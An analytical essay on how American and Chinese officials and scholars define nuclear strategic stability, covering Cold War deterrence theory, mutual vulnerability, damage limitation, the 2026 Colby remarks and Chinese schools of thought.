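# What the United States and China mean by strategic stability, and what follows for AI

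## What does strategic stability mean?

Strategic stability is a term from nuclear strategy. In its narrow sense, it means that nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first or to build up their forces. American strategists worked the idea out in the 1950s with the Soviet Union in mind, and American officials still mostly use the phrase this way. Chinese officials also say they want strategic stability, but they often mean more by it, including political respect, restraint in missile defence and a sound relationship overall.

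The United States and China have continued to disagree about what strategic stability means through stalled nuclear talks and into the 2026 summits between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Because they define it differently, they may well disagree about which kinds of competition in artificial intelligence (AI) endanger it. Both governments draw on the same nuclear theory.

### Striking first and striking second

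Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to punish it. According to *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013), the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that the atomic bomb made this threat overwhelming, because no victory would be worth the retaliation. Within weeks, William Borden published a more pessimistic book. He expected attackers to target the other side's atomic forces, and he thought a well-planned surprise attack could win the war by destroying the enemy's ability to retaliate.

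Brodie's threat works only if the weapons needed to carry it out survive an attack, which was doubtful in the early 1950s. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the research institute RAND, calculated that 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers that the United States would move to overseas bases before a war. In 1953 the United States had 1,169 bombs and the Soviet Union had 120, but the larger American arsenal did not protect the bombers from such an attack.

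So strategists began to distinguish the ability to launch a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them, from second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing such an attack. Only second-strike capability deters. Wohlstetter wrote in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that to deter an attack means "being able to strike back in spite of it."

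### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

President Dwight Eisenhower's interim answer to the vulnerability of his bombers was to get them into the air first, on warning of a Soviet attack. For one side alone this makes sense. The trouble appeared when analysts asked what Soviet commanders would do with vulnerable bombers of their own. Presumably the same thing. (Colby and Gerson's volume is candid that this was an inference: the Americans had almost no evidence of how Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons.)

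In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players could end up at war because each one's fear of the other's fear multiplied a small initial chance of attack. The usual illustration is a householder who comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, as a 2017 talk to the American Physical Society put it, but their fears feed on each other and one of them may shoot. If whoever got shot could always shoot back, firing first would no longer save either man, and both would have time to edge towards the door. Similarly, there is crisis stability between nuclear powers when neither side gains by using nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

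Arms-race stability, the peacetime counterpart, exists when neither side gains by building up its forces. It can fail when one state fears that a rival could destroy its weapons in a first strike, and builds more so that some would survive. The rival sees the larger arsenal but not the fear behind it, and builds more in turn. If the first state had been able to protect its original weapons, it would have had no reason to start.

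In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) treats crisis stability and arms race stability as a single problem on different timescales. A state that fears a first strike against its nuclear weapons can fire them within minutes, disperse them within hours or days, move them to new sites within months, or build more over years. In one of his cases, Defence Minister Lin Biao ordered China's nuclear forces onto alert on 18 October 1969, during the border crisis with the Soviet Union, because he feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack. In another, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned in 1962 that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer, which seems to have helped persuade him to put missiles in Cuba. Acton concludes that fear of a first strike has led states to do dangerous things with their nuclear weapons, though it has never yet led one to use them.

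He also thinks Cold War theorists worried too much about a massive disarming strike. In a war with the United States, only Russia could come close to attempting one. A frightened weaker state is more likely to fire a few weapons, hoping to scare its opponent into backing down.

### Why the theory wants both sides exposed

No single person invented the concept, but Schelling and Morton Halperin did most to turn it into a programme for diplomacy. Their 1961 book, *Strategy and Arms Control*, came out of a summer study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It began with the problem that strategic weapons may give a huge advantage to whoever starts the war. Rivals could reduce that advantage by working together. Schelling described arms control as "military collaboration with potential enemies" in an essay from the period, reprinted as Schelling (2005).

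This is a different aim from disarmament, and sometimes an opposed one. Schelling, in *The strategy of conflict* (1960), noticed that on some questions, such as a ceiling on missiles, the fear of surprise attack can reverse the usual answer. A toy calculation shows how. Give each side N missiles with one warhead apiece, and suppose each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying one enemy missile on the ground. After a first strike with everything, the victim can expect to have N × (1 − 0.8) missiles left:

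- with 100 missiles each, 20 survive;
- with 20 missiles each, 4 survive.

If a country believes it needs ten surviving missiles to deter an attack, the larger arsenals are stable and the smaller ones are not. The numbers are invented, but any state with a small force, as China had for decades, risks having too few missiles that would survive an attack.

The theory requires mutual vulnerability, a condition in which each side can retaliate whatever the other does first, because its weapons are protected and the other side's cities are exposed. Schelling called a weapon "good" if it could only hurt people and "bad" if it could destroy the other side's striking force, since only the second kind gives an advantage to whoever shoots first. Officials took time to get used to the idea of mutual vulnerability. In 1955, a panel advising Eisenhower foresaw a period in which neither superpower could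 win a nuclear war. The panel called that prospect "fraught with danger" and urged the government to delay it as long as possible. Strategists later regarded the same condition as the hallmark of stability.

In this theory, a government gains nothing by striking first in a crisis if it can't prevent retaliation, and it doesn't need more missiles for deterrence if its own ability to retaliate is already safe. Missile defence can undermine this stability because a shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike, which makes striking first more attractive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted such shields for that reason. In 1999, the United States and Russia still called it "a cornerstone of strategic stability," in a statement printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United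 States* (1999).

Two countries can be vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons without either accepting this as policy. *A Precarious Triangle* (Schoff and Li 2017) distinguishes the technical judgement of whether a country can retaliate from the strategic choice its rival makes about whether to accept that vulnerability or try to escape it. According to Acton, Soviet leaders never accepted mutual vulnerability as a goal, and they kept building up their nuclear forces long after their ability to retaliate was secure. Acton doesn't think this invalidated the theory of strategic stability, because it is especially important that a rival who plans to fight and win a nuclear war does not fear a first strike. The United States could do much to reduce that fear on its own, mainly by putting missiles on submarines. The submarines were hard to find, and for most of the Cold War their missiles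 were too inaccurate to threaten Soviet missiles. Still, he grants that the disagreement over mutual vulnerability made joint measures harder to negotiate.

### What Washington and Moscow agreed in 1990

By the end of the Cold War, the two governments were able to put much of this in writing. In the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations*, issued on 1 June 1990, they promised to finish the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) that year and then open further talks "without delay." In those talks they would emphasize removing incentives for a nuclear first strike, giving priority to weapons that could survive an attack, and reducing the number of warheads on each missile or bomber.

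The toy calculation shows why that last item mattered. When every missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use all 100 of its missiles to hit the enemy's 100, which leaves it with none while 20 of the enemy's survive. If each missile carries ten warheads, the same attack takes ten missiles and leaves the attacker with 90. Missiles with many warheads give an advantage to the side that shoots first, and they are also the most tempting targets.

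The two sides also agreed to discuss the relationship between offensive and defensive arms, and to exchange information at the start of each year, for as long as START lasted, on planned changes in their strategic forces. These commitments set no numerical limits. They bound the two sides to negotiate towards a described goal, with inspections to follow. In *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*, Trenin (2019) reads the statement as defining strategic stability as the absence of incentives for a first nuclear strike. The text lists aims and doesn't quite define the term, but Trenin is right about its emphasis. The statement doesn't mention trade, ideology or respect for each other's core interests.

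### Three usages of one phrase

Other speakers put much more into the phrase. Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary at the later New START talks, sorted the usages at a military symposium in Omaha in 2011. Acton reports them as follows, from the narrowest to the widest:

1. Nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms-race stability).
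2. Nuclear-armed states are not in armed conflict with one another.
3. States in a region, or in the world, enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations.

The list is now widely used. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) takes the first usage as its baseline and ties it to the 1990 statement. The Chinese scholar Zhu Junwei sets out all three usages in *Talk, Talk, Talk* (2024) to explain why Beijing and Washington have no agreed definition.

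Call the first usage the narrow view: it confines stability to nuclear incentives. Call the third the broad view, which extends stability to the whole political relationship. Perkovich (2022), in *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability*, has drafted a sample of what a broad definition might require. Washington would not try to subvert the Chinese government or encourage Taiwan to move towards independence. Beijing would not change the status of any territory by physical means, and navies and coast guards would follow codes of conduct in disputed waters. None of these promises concerns a nuclear weapon. (Perkovich is an American, so the broad view is not a Chinese peculiarity.)

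A relationship can become more stable in the broad sense without becoming more stable in the narrow one. Suppose two presidents meet, pledge mutual respect and reopen trade talks. On the broad view, the relationship is now more stable. But the missiles have not moved and are just as accurate, so a general who feared before the meeting that his launchers would not survive an attack has the same reason to fear it afterward. Warmer relations do make an attack less likely, and Acton concedes that the main causes of war are political. His case for the narrow view is only that, if relations break down anyway, it is better that neither side feels pressed to shoot first.

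More of one kind of stability might also sometimes mean less of another. During the Cold War some American strategists favoured damage limitation, which meant reducing an enemy's retaliation by destroying its weapons before launch or intercepting them in flight. They accepted that this might make Moscow slightly quicker to fire in a crisis, but argued that it would also make Moscow less inclined to invade Western Europe, and so make war of any kind less likely. At a discussion hosted by the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Elbridge Colby made the related objection that a narrow focus on avoiding nuclear use can weaken the deterrence of major conventional war. The underlying worry, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox, is that if both sides feel sure nuclear war won't happen, one of them may feel freer to start a smaller conflict.

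Acton takes such disputes as a reason to keep the definition narrow, because using one term for both goals obscures the choice between them. This seems right as a point about clarity, though it doesn't settle which risk to take. Linton Brooks, a former American arms negotiator who wrote the US chapter for Schoff and Li, is more willing to widen the term to cover conventional war, since a nuclear war would almost certainly grow out of one. But he also recognizes that if the term is widened too far, it becomes another name for foreign and military policy as a whole.

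### Why the Soviet case was easier

When the theory took shape, the two superpowers were badly mismatched, and the United States responded with a plan to strike first. By the time of the 1990 statement, their arsenals were roughly equal, which made it much easier to base negotiations on the narrow view. The same limit could apply to both sides and constrain them about equally. Neither had to give up its chance of catching up, and a yearly exchange of force plans exposed both to a similar degree. The two governments could negotiate over warheads without settling their political disputes.

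Much of the Chinese literature that Acton cites treats this balance as part of what strategic stability means. On that reading, a theory developed for equal powers does not directly apply to China, whose arsenal is still a fraction of the size of the American one.

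## What do American officials and scholars mean by stability with China?

American governments have applied the phrase to China anyway. In the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of US nuclear policy, the Obama administration made promoting "strategic stability" with China an explicit aim but, as Schoff and Li point out, didn't define the term. Twelve years later, Perkovich complained that American officials still mentioned strategic stability often but rarely defined it, and had perhaps never discussed its meaning with senior Chinese counterparts.

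There is no official American definition of stability with China to compare with a Chinese one. American strategy documents have changed in emphasis over time, and former officials and scholars have long argued about whether the United States should admit that it can't stop China from retaliating.

### The official record since 2010

The Obama administration's review centred on strategic stability, while the first Trump administration's centred on rivalry between great powers. The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) set out "tailored" strategies for particular adversaries and "tailored assurance" for allies. It also presented the United States as having already held back. In a passage that Erickson (2018), in *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, lists among those bearing on China, it said the United States had "deployed no new nuclear capabilities" for over two decades,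 implying that if an arms race had begun, another country had started it.

The Biden administration prepared its National Defense Strategy and its nuclear review together. The strategy (Department of Defense, 2022) called China "the pacing challenge," roughly the rival against which the department measures its own forces. The *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (Department of Defense, 2022) reaffirmed "strong and credible extended deterrence," the promise to protect allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. That promise is the main reason Washington finds it hard to offer Beijing any reassurance about nuclear weapons.

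The National Defense Strategy of 2026 is much milder about China. It doesn't list China as a threat, according to Mondo's *Nova Nacionalna odbrambena strategija SAD*, a Bosnian news report. The second Trump administration wants a favourable military balance in the Indo-Pacific, though not in order to dominate, humiliate or strangle China, and it hopes for a decent peace that favours Americans and that China can also accept. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy and a co-editor of the 2013 volume on strategic stability, likewise told a Senate committee in March that the United States did not want to strangle China or change its form of government. But according to Kommersant's *Пентагон заявил о планах проанализировать ядерную стратегию США*, a Russian newspaper report, he also said that the prospect of China reaching nuclear parity called for a fundamental rethink.

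Under Perkovich's example of a broad definition, Washington would promise not to subvert the Chinese government. Colby offered something close to that promise, but he presented it as a description of American strategy and didn't call it strategic stability. He reported a problem with the nuclear balance, which is all the narrow view covers, and offered no reassurance about it.

The United States will not issue a new Nuclear Posture Review, so there will be no definition of stability to look for there. Colby (2026), in *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, told a military audience near Omaha in August that the 2018 review had already covered declaratory policy (what the government says publicly about when it might use nuclear weapons). The Pentagon was instead reviewing its employment guidance, which directs how commanders plan for nuclear use, and it did not design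 that review for the public. He defended this reticence as a return to Cold War habits. The United States could safely publish its military problems in detail in the 1990s, he argued, because it had no serious rival. The reticence may be sensible military practice, but it means Chinese officials have to rely on speeches and press reports to infer what the United States now means by stability.

### Two attempts at a definition

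*Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition* (Kim, 2021), a United States Institute of Peace volume, paired six American experts with six Chinese ones. One of the Americans was Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear and missile defence policy. According to Roberts, two nuclear-armed adversaries have a stable relationship when neither sees a growing risk of war or other military threats to its interests, a need to strike first if war comes, or a chance to gain a significant advantage by changing its forces.

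The need to strike first is a matter of crisis stability, and the chance of advantage is a matter of arms-race stability. The growing risk of war goes beyond the narrow view, as Roberts recognizes. He thinks experts exaggerate the difference between the two countries when they say that only China has a broad view. Americans also have one, he argues, about the risk of war in a changing international system, but they don't usually discuss it as strategic stability. The 2026 strategy fits his description well.

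Most American proposals for talks still assume the narrow view. Many contributors to Kim's volume wanted to separate strategic stability from other bilateral issues and protect it from swings in the relationship. This is good advice if stability is about incentives to fire missiles, because those incentives matter most when relations are bad, but it hardly makes sense if stability is the condition of the whole relationship.

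Perkovich tries to join the two views by defining stability in layers. In peacetime, it would consist of political restraints, such as his proposed promises on Taiwan. If those failed and a crisis began, stability would mean that both governments were determined to end it without force and had some confidence in each other's determination. If fighting began anyway, stability would mean that neither believed it could "win" by using nuclear weapons first. Only this last condition resembles the usual American definition.

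Like Linton Brooks, he widens the term beyond nuclear weapons because a conventional war could turn nuclear. He adds that both countries rely to some extent on the same sensors and communications for conventional and nuclear operations, so a cyberattack meant to blind China's conventional forces might look to Beijing like preparation for an attack on its nuclear forces.

An American at the 2017 workshop that Schoff and Li report on shared Brooks's worry about widening the term too far, and said the concept would then be "never going to be reliable." The existing concept arguably hasn't been very reliable either, since nobody in government would define it. But the objection is somewhat persuasive against Perkovich's peacetime layer, under which the two governments would have to settle the question of Taiwan before they could call themselves stable. He concedes that this currently looks politically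 impossible.

### Should Washington admit that it is vulnerable?

The American, Chinese and Japanese experts at that workshop generally agreed that China could retaliate against the United States with nuclear weapons. Yet Washington has traditionally refused Chinese requests to recognize mutual vulnerability.

The United States has promised to defend Japan. If China considered seizing some Japanese islands, it might be deterred partly by the possibility that the United States would escalate if it were losing, eventually to nuclear weapons. But if China can respond by destroying American cities, it is reasonable to question whether a president would ever use them for the islands. Everyone involved already knows this, but a formal American declaration of mutual vulnerability would still invite people in Tokyo and Beijing to dwell on it.

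American experts disagree about how to handle mutual vulnerability with China, and about why their government has been silent on it. One participant in Schoff and Li's workshop described two American schools. People in one accept mutual vulnerability as "a fact of life," while those in the other publicly reject it out of sensitivity to allies, and some of them also want to reduce it. Another participant said this left out the Obama administration, which had neither built forces to cancel out China's deterrent nor explicitly promised not to. In this participant's account, the administration made no such promise because of China's reaction rather than Japan's concerns. Its early attempts at reassurance had seemed to strike China and Russia as weakness, so it stopped making them. Roberts says more generally that Beijing may read American restraint as appeasement or decline.

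Perkovich thinks the United States should acknowledge mutual vulnerability anyway. He first had to define the term, because he found that neither supporters nor opponents of the idea had done so. By his definition, two countries are mutually vulnerable when each could suffer destruction from the other that it can't physically prevent and that would outweigh the value it places on whatever they are fighting over.

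This definition requires more than the ability to retaliate, and it makes vulnerability depend on the dispute. A few warheads on American cities would do the United States far more harm than losing a disputed reef. It is harder to say whether that harm would outweigh the value of defending a major ally. If Beijing cares much more about Taiwan than Washington does, the damage D may far exceed the value V for the United States but exceed it only slightly, or not at all, for China. China might then take risks that the United States would not. Perkovich calls this an inescapable uncertainty of deterrence.

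Still, Perkovich argues that China has the means to build enough weapons to overwhelm any American defence, whether or not it has done so yet, and that policy should start from that fact. Roberts, whom he quotes, agrees that the United States will live with mutual vulnerability "whether or not it accepts it in a political sense," and that it can't plan sensibly for competition or dialogue until it is clear about this. If Washington declared that it accepts mutual vulnerability, Perkovich hopes that allies would spend more on defences that might stop a Chinese attack, such as better-protected air bases, resilient communications and anti-submarine warfare. The declaration would also test whether Chinese leaders are willing to talk seriously. If they still refused, Washington would find it easier to rally other countries against China's build-up. He would make the declaration without waiting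 for a concession, since China has little reason to offer one in return for an acknowledgement of what is already true.

Matthew Costlow, an American critic whom Perkovich quotes, fears that Beijing would instead take an American acknowledgment of mutual vulnerability as a promise to sacrifice any American interest that conflicts with China's. He thinks China would then press its territorial claims harder, and allies who rely on the United States would be alarmed. He also rejects the argument that mutual vulnerability is a fact, saying that talk of it amounts to "recognizing that reality is what the state makes of it." He is partly right, because the number of Chinese warheads that could reach the United States after an American first strike depends partly on what the United States builds. But it also depends on what China builds in response, which his remark omits.

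In August 2026 Colby, a senior official, came close to the acknowledgement that Perkovich wanted. He told an audience in Omaha that because both countries have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate." The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) contrasts this remark with the traditional refusal to make such an acknowledgement. But Colby was speaking in a public interview, and he confirmed at the same event that declaratory policy would not change.

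### The stability–instability paradox

Costlow's fear is a form of the stability–instability paradox, an old idea in deterrence theory. Robert Jervis wrote in 1984 that the more stable the balance is at the level of all-out nuclear war, the "less stable at lower levels of violence" it becomes. Michael Krepon, summarizing the idea in 2010, compared nuclear retaliation to an insurance policy that allows each side to provoke crises and sponsor proxy wars.

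Japanese experts gave Schoff and Li a regional version. China and North Korea have road-mobile missiles that Japan and South Korea cannot hit, and China's conventional forces are growing. American forces make up for much of this. A few Japanese participants accepted that some mutual vulnerability between the United States and China might be unavoidable, but thought Japan would be in danger if that vulnerability thoroughly deterred the United States from using nuclear weapons in the region. Some American and Japanese participants even spoke of the "potential desirability of instability," since a risk of escalation might discourage every kind of attack. Not all of their colleagues agreed, and the Chinese participants rejected the premise.

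The argument is plausible as a claim about incentives but much weaker as a reason for official silence. If China's missiles allow it to retaliate, it already has the insurance policy, whatever an American president says. Silence would help only if Chinese leaders doubted their own deterrent, or if they would learn something new about American resolve from a declaration. Perkovich thinks they already believe that the United States seeks military superiority and regime change in China, and he sees no reason why a kind statement would persuade them otherwise. Masashi Murano, a Japanese specialist, thinks a declaration could make Beijing more aggressive, but he also expects China to become more assertive regardless of what Washington says.

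The paradox also requires leaders to be quite confident that a small war will stay small. American policymakers don't seem to be. At the 2017 workshop, they described the most likely path to nuclear war as a conventional fight over Taiwan or a skirmish in disputed waters. The Chinese experts there drew a much firmer line between conventional and nuclear war. This lends some support to the Japanese fear, since a government that expects a conventional war to stay conventional may be more willing to fight one.

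The historical cases are mixed. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, when China's nuclear force was small and so vulnerable that its leaders feared losing it. Nuclear instability did not prevent that conflict. Ukraine fits the paradox better, at least in part. Russia fought a large conventional war while NATO governments, wary of nuclear escalation, kept their own forces out. Yet Perkovich also credits NATO's nuclear weapons with deterring Russia from attacking Ukraine's supply lines. In that war, the extra freedom to use force seems to have ended roughly at NATO's border. This is mildly reassuring for Japan, which has a security treaty that Washington says covers the disputed Senkaku Islands (Diaoyu in Chinese), but less so for Taiwan, which has no such treaty.

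China has used its coast guard and civilian fishing fleets to press its maritime claims, and American and Japanese scholars think this has brought the parties one small step from military conflict. China did this without any American acknowledgement of vulnerability. This may be the paradox at work, because Beijing already had its nuclear deterrent, but it is hard to read as evidence that withholding the acknowledgement prevents such behaviour.

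The effect on allies remains a real concern, because a declaration could shake Japanese confidence in the United States even if it changed nothing in Beijing.

### Can the United States escape?

If the paradox is right and vulnerability is the problem, the logical remedy is limiting the damage a nuclear attack could do, rather than staying silent about the vulnerability. The Atlantic Council's *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence* lists damage limitation, where practicable, among the longstanding requirements of American nuclear strategy.

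In 2016 Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter asked in the journal *International Security* whether the United States should reject mutually assured destruction (MAD) with China. They concluded that it should not pursue damage limitation, because the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. Their article prompted correspondence in the journal, and the question remains open.

Damage limitation could reduce the number of Americans killed in a nuclear war. A president who expected fewer deaths might also make more believable threats on behalf of Japan, which is why damage limitation appeals to people who worry about allies. The drawbacks are a faster arms race and a stronger reason for China to fire early in a crisis. Roberts noted that China might move to launch on warning, which means firing its land-based missiles once it detected an incoming attack. That would protect the missiles but leave very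 little time to find out whether the warning was false.

Li Bin, the Chinese nuclear expert who wrote the companion essay to Roberts's, argues that the size of the American arsenal makes little difference to how many Chinese missiles would survive an attack. A mobile missile survives if the Americans can't find it, however many warheads they have. The number left after an attack is therefore proportional to the number of mobile missiles China started with.

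Some invented numbers show how demanding the task is. Suppose China has 100 mobile missiles, and the United States has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the rest. On average five survive, and the chance of destroying all of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. At 99 percent the average falls to one, and the chance of a clean sweep rises to 37 percent. If China then doubles its force to 200, the chance drops to 13 percent. (Real outcomes would not be independent. A breakthrough in tracking might expose most of the missiles at once, and one good hiding place might save a dozen.)

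Supporters of damage limitation can fairly answer that the aim is to limit damage, and that five warheads would kill far fewer people than 100. That difference would matter enormously in a war. But five warheads may still satisfy Perkovich's D > V for nearly anything the two countries are likely to fight about. The United States could therefore spend heavily and save many lives if war came, but be just as deterred beforehand.

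Since Li wrote in early 2021, China has been building hundreds of missile silos. These are fixed targets, so the number of American warheads begins to matter again. Advocates of a larger US strategic force say it may be needed to deter Russia and China if the United States has to fight both, at once or one after the other. Opponents expect both countries to expand their own forces in response. Perkovich asks why either rival would agree to a lower limit than the United States if Washington insists on enough weapons for two enemies. If Russia and China each had 1,000 warheads and the United States had 2,000 to match their total, each would face an American arsenal twice the size of its own.

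The second Trump administration may be moving away from damage limitation. On 5 August 2026 NBC News reported that the Pentagon's review would give less weight to strategic forces and to the traditional requirement to stop an enemy from retaliating. Colby was vaguer in Omaha, where, according to the Arms Control Association, he said that a plausible plan could not consist only of blowing up the world, or of destroying the enemy's weapons and declaring the problem solved. He wanted limited options that a president might rationally use, which probably means more types of tactical nuclear weapon, with shorter ranges and smaller yields.

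This approach is a way to live with vulnerability while keeping the nuclear promise to allies, because a threat to use one small weapon is easier to believe than a threat to begin mutual destruction. It could both strengthen and weaken stability in the narrow sense. Giving up on disarming China would reduce Chinese fears of a first strike, but weapons suited to limited use might make it more tempting to go first. Neither Colby nor Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, made clear whether these weapons were meant for starting a nuclear exchange or answering one. In 2022, Perkovich complained that no critic of accepting mutual vulnerability had explained how they would keep a nuclear war limited. Colby's reference to options that "stand the chance of favorably managing escalation" expresses a hope but doesn't answer that complaint.

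Some Republicans in Congress want more than this. One unnamed staffer told NBC that it was hard to imagine a study further from Trump's stated aim of making the nuclear deterrent "great again." Congress has already funded the reopening of missile tubes on American submarines and ordered the Pentagon to plan for extra warheads on land-based missiles. In Omaha, neither Colby nor Correll directly said whether the deployed strategic force would grow to cover more targets in Russia and China, a decision that the Biden administration had also put off.

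Trump has described the balance as a race, saying of China on 20 November 2026, "They'll catch us within 10 years." *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (Tang, 2026) notes that the Pentagon counted a Chinese stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. On 19 November, Trump had joined Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in affirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought," much as the 2021 volume had recommended to Washington and Beijing. The statement comes close to Perkovich's condition for stability in wartime, but it doesn't oblige anyone to stop trying to escape vulnerability. Ronald Reagan agreed to it with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, two years after announcing a programme to shield the United States from Soviet missiles.

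## What do Chinese officials and scholars mean by strategic stability?

In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, the nuclear expert Li Bin describes two schools of thought among his Chinese colleagues, though Americans often talk as if there were only one Chinese view of strategic stability. One school takes a holistic approach and treats strategic stability as the overall stability of relations among nations, which depends on many things besides nuclear weapons. The other takes what Li calls a reductionist approach and considers a situation stable when there is little incentive to launch a nuclear attack or engage in an arms race.

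The holistic school holds the broad view, and the reductionist school holds the narrow view, in almost the same words Edward Warner used in Omaha. Li notes that the reductionists are closer to the original theory. The disagreement therefore exists within China as well as between the two countries. An American arms controller and a Chinese missile expert may mean the same thing by strategic stability, while a Chinese diplomat means something else.

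### Who belongs to which school

Li names Men Honghua, a professor at Tongji University, as the representative of the holistic school. Men and his collaborators have published several papers on their approach, including one in 2023 on US–China relations and strategic stability in the Asia-Pacific. Li counts himself, other technical experts and some military scholars, such as Lu Yin, among the reductionists. Lu has written a book on strategic stability.

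The holistic school has more influence on diplomacy. According to Li, it is widely influential among international relations scholars and foreign policy practitioners. The reductionists have a narrower academic following, but they often research nuclear strategy and take part in nuclear dialogues with foreigners. This probably gives American nuclear experts a slightly misleading picture of Chinese views, because many of the Chinese they meet already share their definition.

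Even so, general topics are often on the agenda when Chinese experts join a nuclear dialogue, and Li thinks this may reflect the holistic philosophy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Stability* gives an American visitor's account of one such meeting, held in Beijing in February 2015. The Chinese experts often brought up America's alliances, especially the one with Japan. Japan had about nine tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium, which it could use to make nuclear explosives, and its government had recently loosened its interpretation of the constitutional limits on its armed forces. Several Chinese strategists also asked whether American policy treated China as a great nuclear power or as an oversized "rogue" state.

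The Japanese constitution is not a nuclear issue, unlike plutonium, which is one by any definition. The question about rogue states is partly about respect. It also has a narrow meaning, because a government might hope to disarm or shield itself from a rogue state but has to accept a major power's arsenal.

Li's holists accept that nuclear weapons matter, but they don't think two governments can deal with nuclear issues by discussing only nuclear weapons. This is largely a claim about causes. Acton wants to make the weapons less dangerous in case politics fails, but a holist could fairly ask why an agreement about weapons would survive the same failure.

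### One word for deterring and coercing

The Chinese word usually translated as "deterrence" is *weishe*, which often has a broader meaning than the English word. In English-language theory, deterrence means persuading an opponent not to do something. Compellence means making an opponent do something or stop what it is already doing, and coercion covers both deterrence and compellence. In *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, Kaufman and Waidelich (2023) found that Chinese authors use *weishe* in different ways. Zhang Wenzong uses it much as an American would, to mean scaring an adversary away from an action, while many others use it for all three ideas. Li Bin defines this wider sense as using force to make the other party feel fear, and he thinks "coercion" may be the better translation. He has identified nine Chinese terms that experts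 use for deterrence, compellence and coercion, often with overlapping meanings.

When American officials describe a policy towards China as deterrence, they mean that the United States will punish an attack and that China can avoid the punishment by not attacking. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University, explains in The Star's *As US rivalry intensifies, Chinese strategists call for new approach* that some Chinese scholars may instead associate the word with humiliation and bullying. Washington has also announced "tailored deterrence," cyber deterrence and space deterrence, and a Chinese reader can take each for a new plan to bully China. Jiang worries that Beijing could conclude that the United States is preparing for nuclear war or nuclear blackmail, and so prepare for the worst itself.

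China's experience of nuclear threats reinforces this reading. Jiang's example is 1953, when President Eisenhower threatened to use nuclear weapons if China refused to negotiate an end to the Korean War. Jiang compares this to a tyrant at the entrance to a village, waving a big stick at unarmed people. In English-language theory, Eisenhower's threat was compellence, because he was demanding that China do something. The Chinese word covers both compellence and deterrence. Jiang says that describing China's own nuclear policy as deterrence was taboo there for a long time. That has changed, and in October 2022 Xi Jinping promised the Communist Party congress "a strong system of strategic deterrence."

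The word "strategic" can also lead Americans to misread that phrase. *How to Avoid Misunderstanding Chinese Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Kulacki, 2024) describes a colleague who heard that China had decided to accelerate its "strategic deterrent capabilities" and assumed this meant nuclear weapons. Kulacki thinks it is highly unlikely that it did. In the United States "strategic" is often a euphemism for "nuclear," but Chinese military writers use it for anything that might decide a conflict, including conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons and AI.

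He is right that the phrase covers much more than nuclear weapons, but Kaufman and Waidelich found that Chinese authors still put them at the core of China's strategic deterrent. The colleague misunderstood the phrase but had reason to suspect that China was building more nuclear weapons, since the Pentagon's estimate of its stockpile roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024.

### How Chinese experts write about stability

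The Kaufman and Waidelich study is a useful check on generalisations about Chinese thinking. They read about four dozen Chinese-language publications by military and civilian authors, mostly from 2017 to 2022. These included official statements, defence white papers, academic articles and several editions of the *Science of Military Strategy*, a reference book from China's military academies. They aimed to cover the range of debate and, where possible, favoured authors likely to know or influence official thinking. They did not claim the sample was perfectly representative.

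Most of these authors defined strategic stability in terms of crisis stability and arms-race stability, drawing heavily on Western theorists of the Cold War. Their definitions sometimes differed in detail from the Western ones. Zou Zhibo and Liu Wei, two senior researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote that crisis stability is high when countries can use existing communication channels to resolve a crisis and restore their previous relations. By Schelling's standard, however, a crisis could be stable even if the two governments never spoke again.

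The authors' main addition to the theory is asymmetric strategic stability, in which two countries have unequal forces but neither can prevent the other from retaliating. They distinguish it from mutually assured destruction, which some of them think only countries with massive arsenals can achieve. A "medium" nuclear power such as China needs only enough surviving weapons to inflict punishment the other side would find too painful. Most of the authors therefore saw no need for parity with the United States, and none called for matching its overall nuclear capability.

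Asymmetric stability lasts only if the stronger country does nothing to undermine the weaker one's ability to retaliate. If it does, the weaker country has to improve its forces to keep up. It is reasonable to ask the stronger country for this restraint, because China could not have disarmed the United States with a few hundred warheads, whereas the United States could conceivably have disarmed China. But the obligation falls mostly on Washington. The 1990 statement with Moscow committed both sides to the same kinds of restraint, while asymmetric stability lets China describe almost any expansion of its own forces as restoring its ability to retaliate. Kaufman and Waidelich say that some of China's recent military modernisation could be understood as an attempt to restore a balance that Chinese authors believe the United States has upset.

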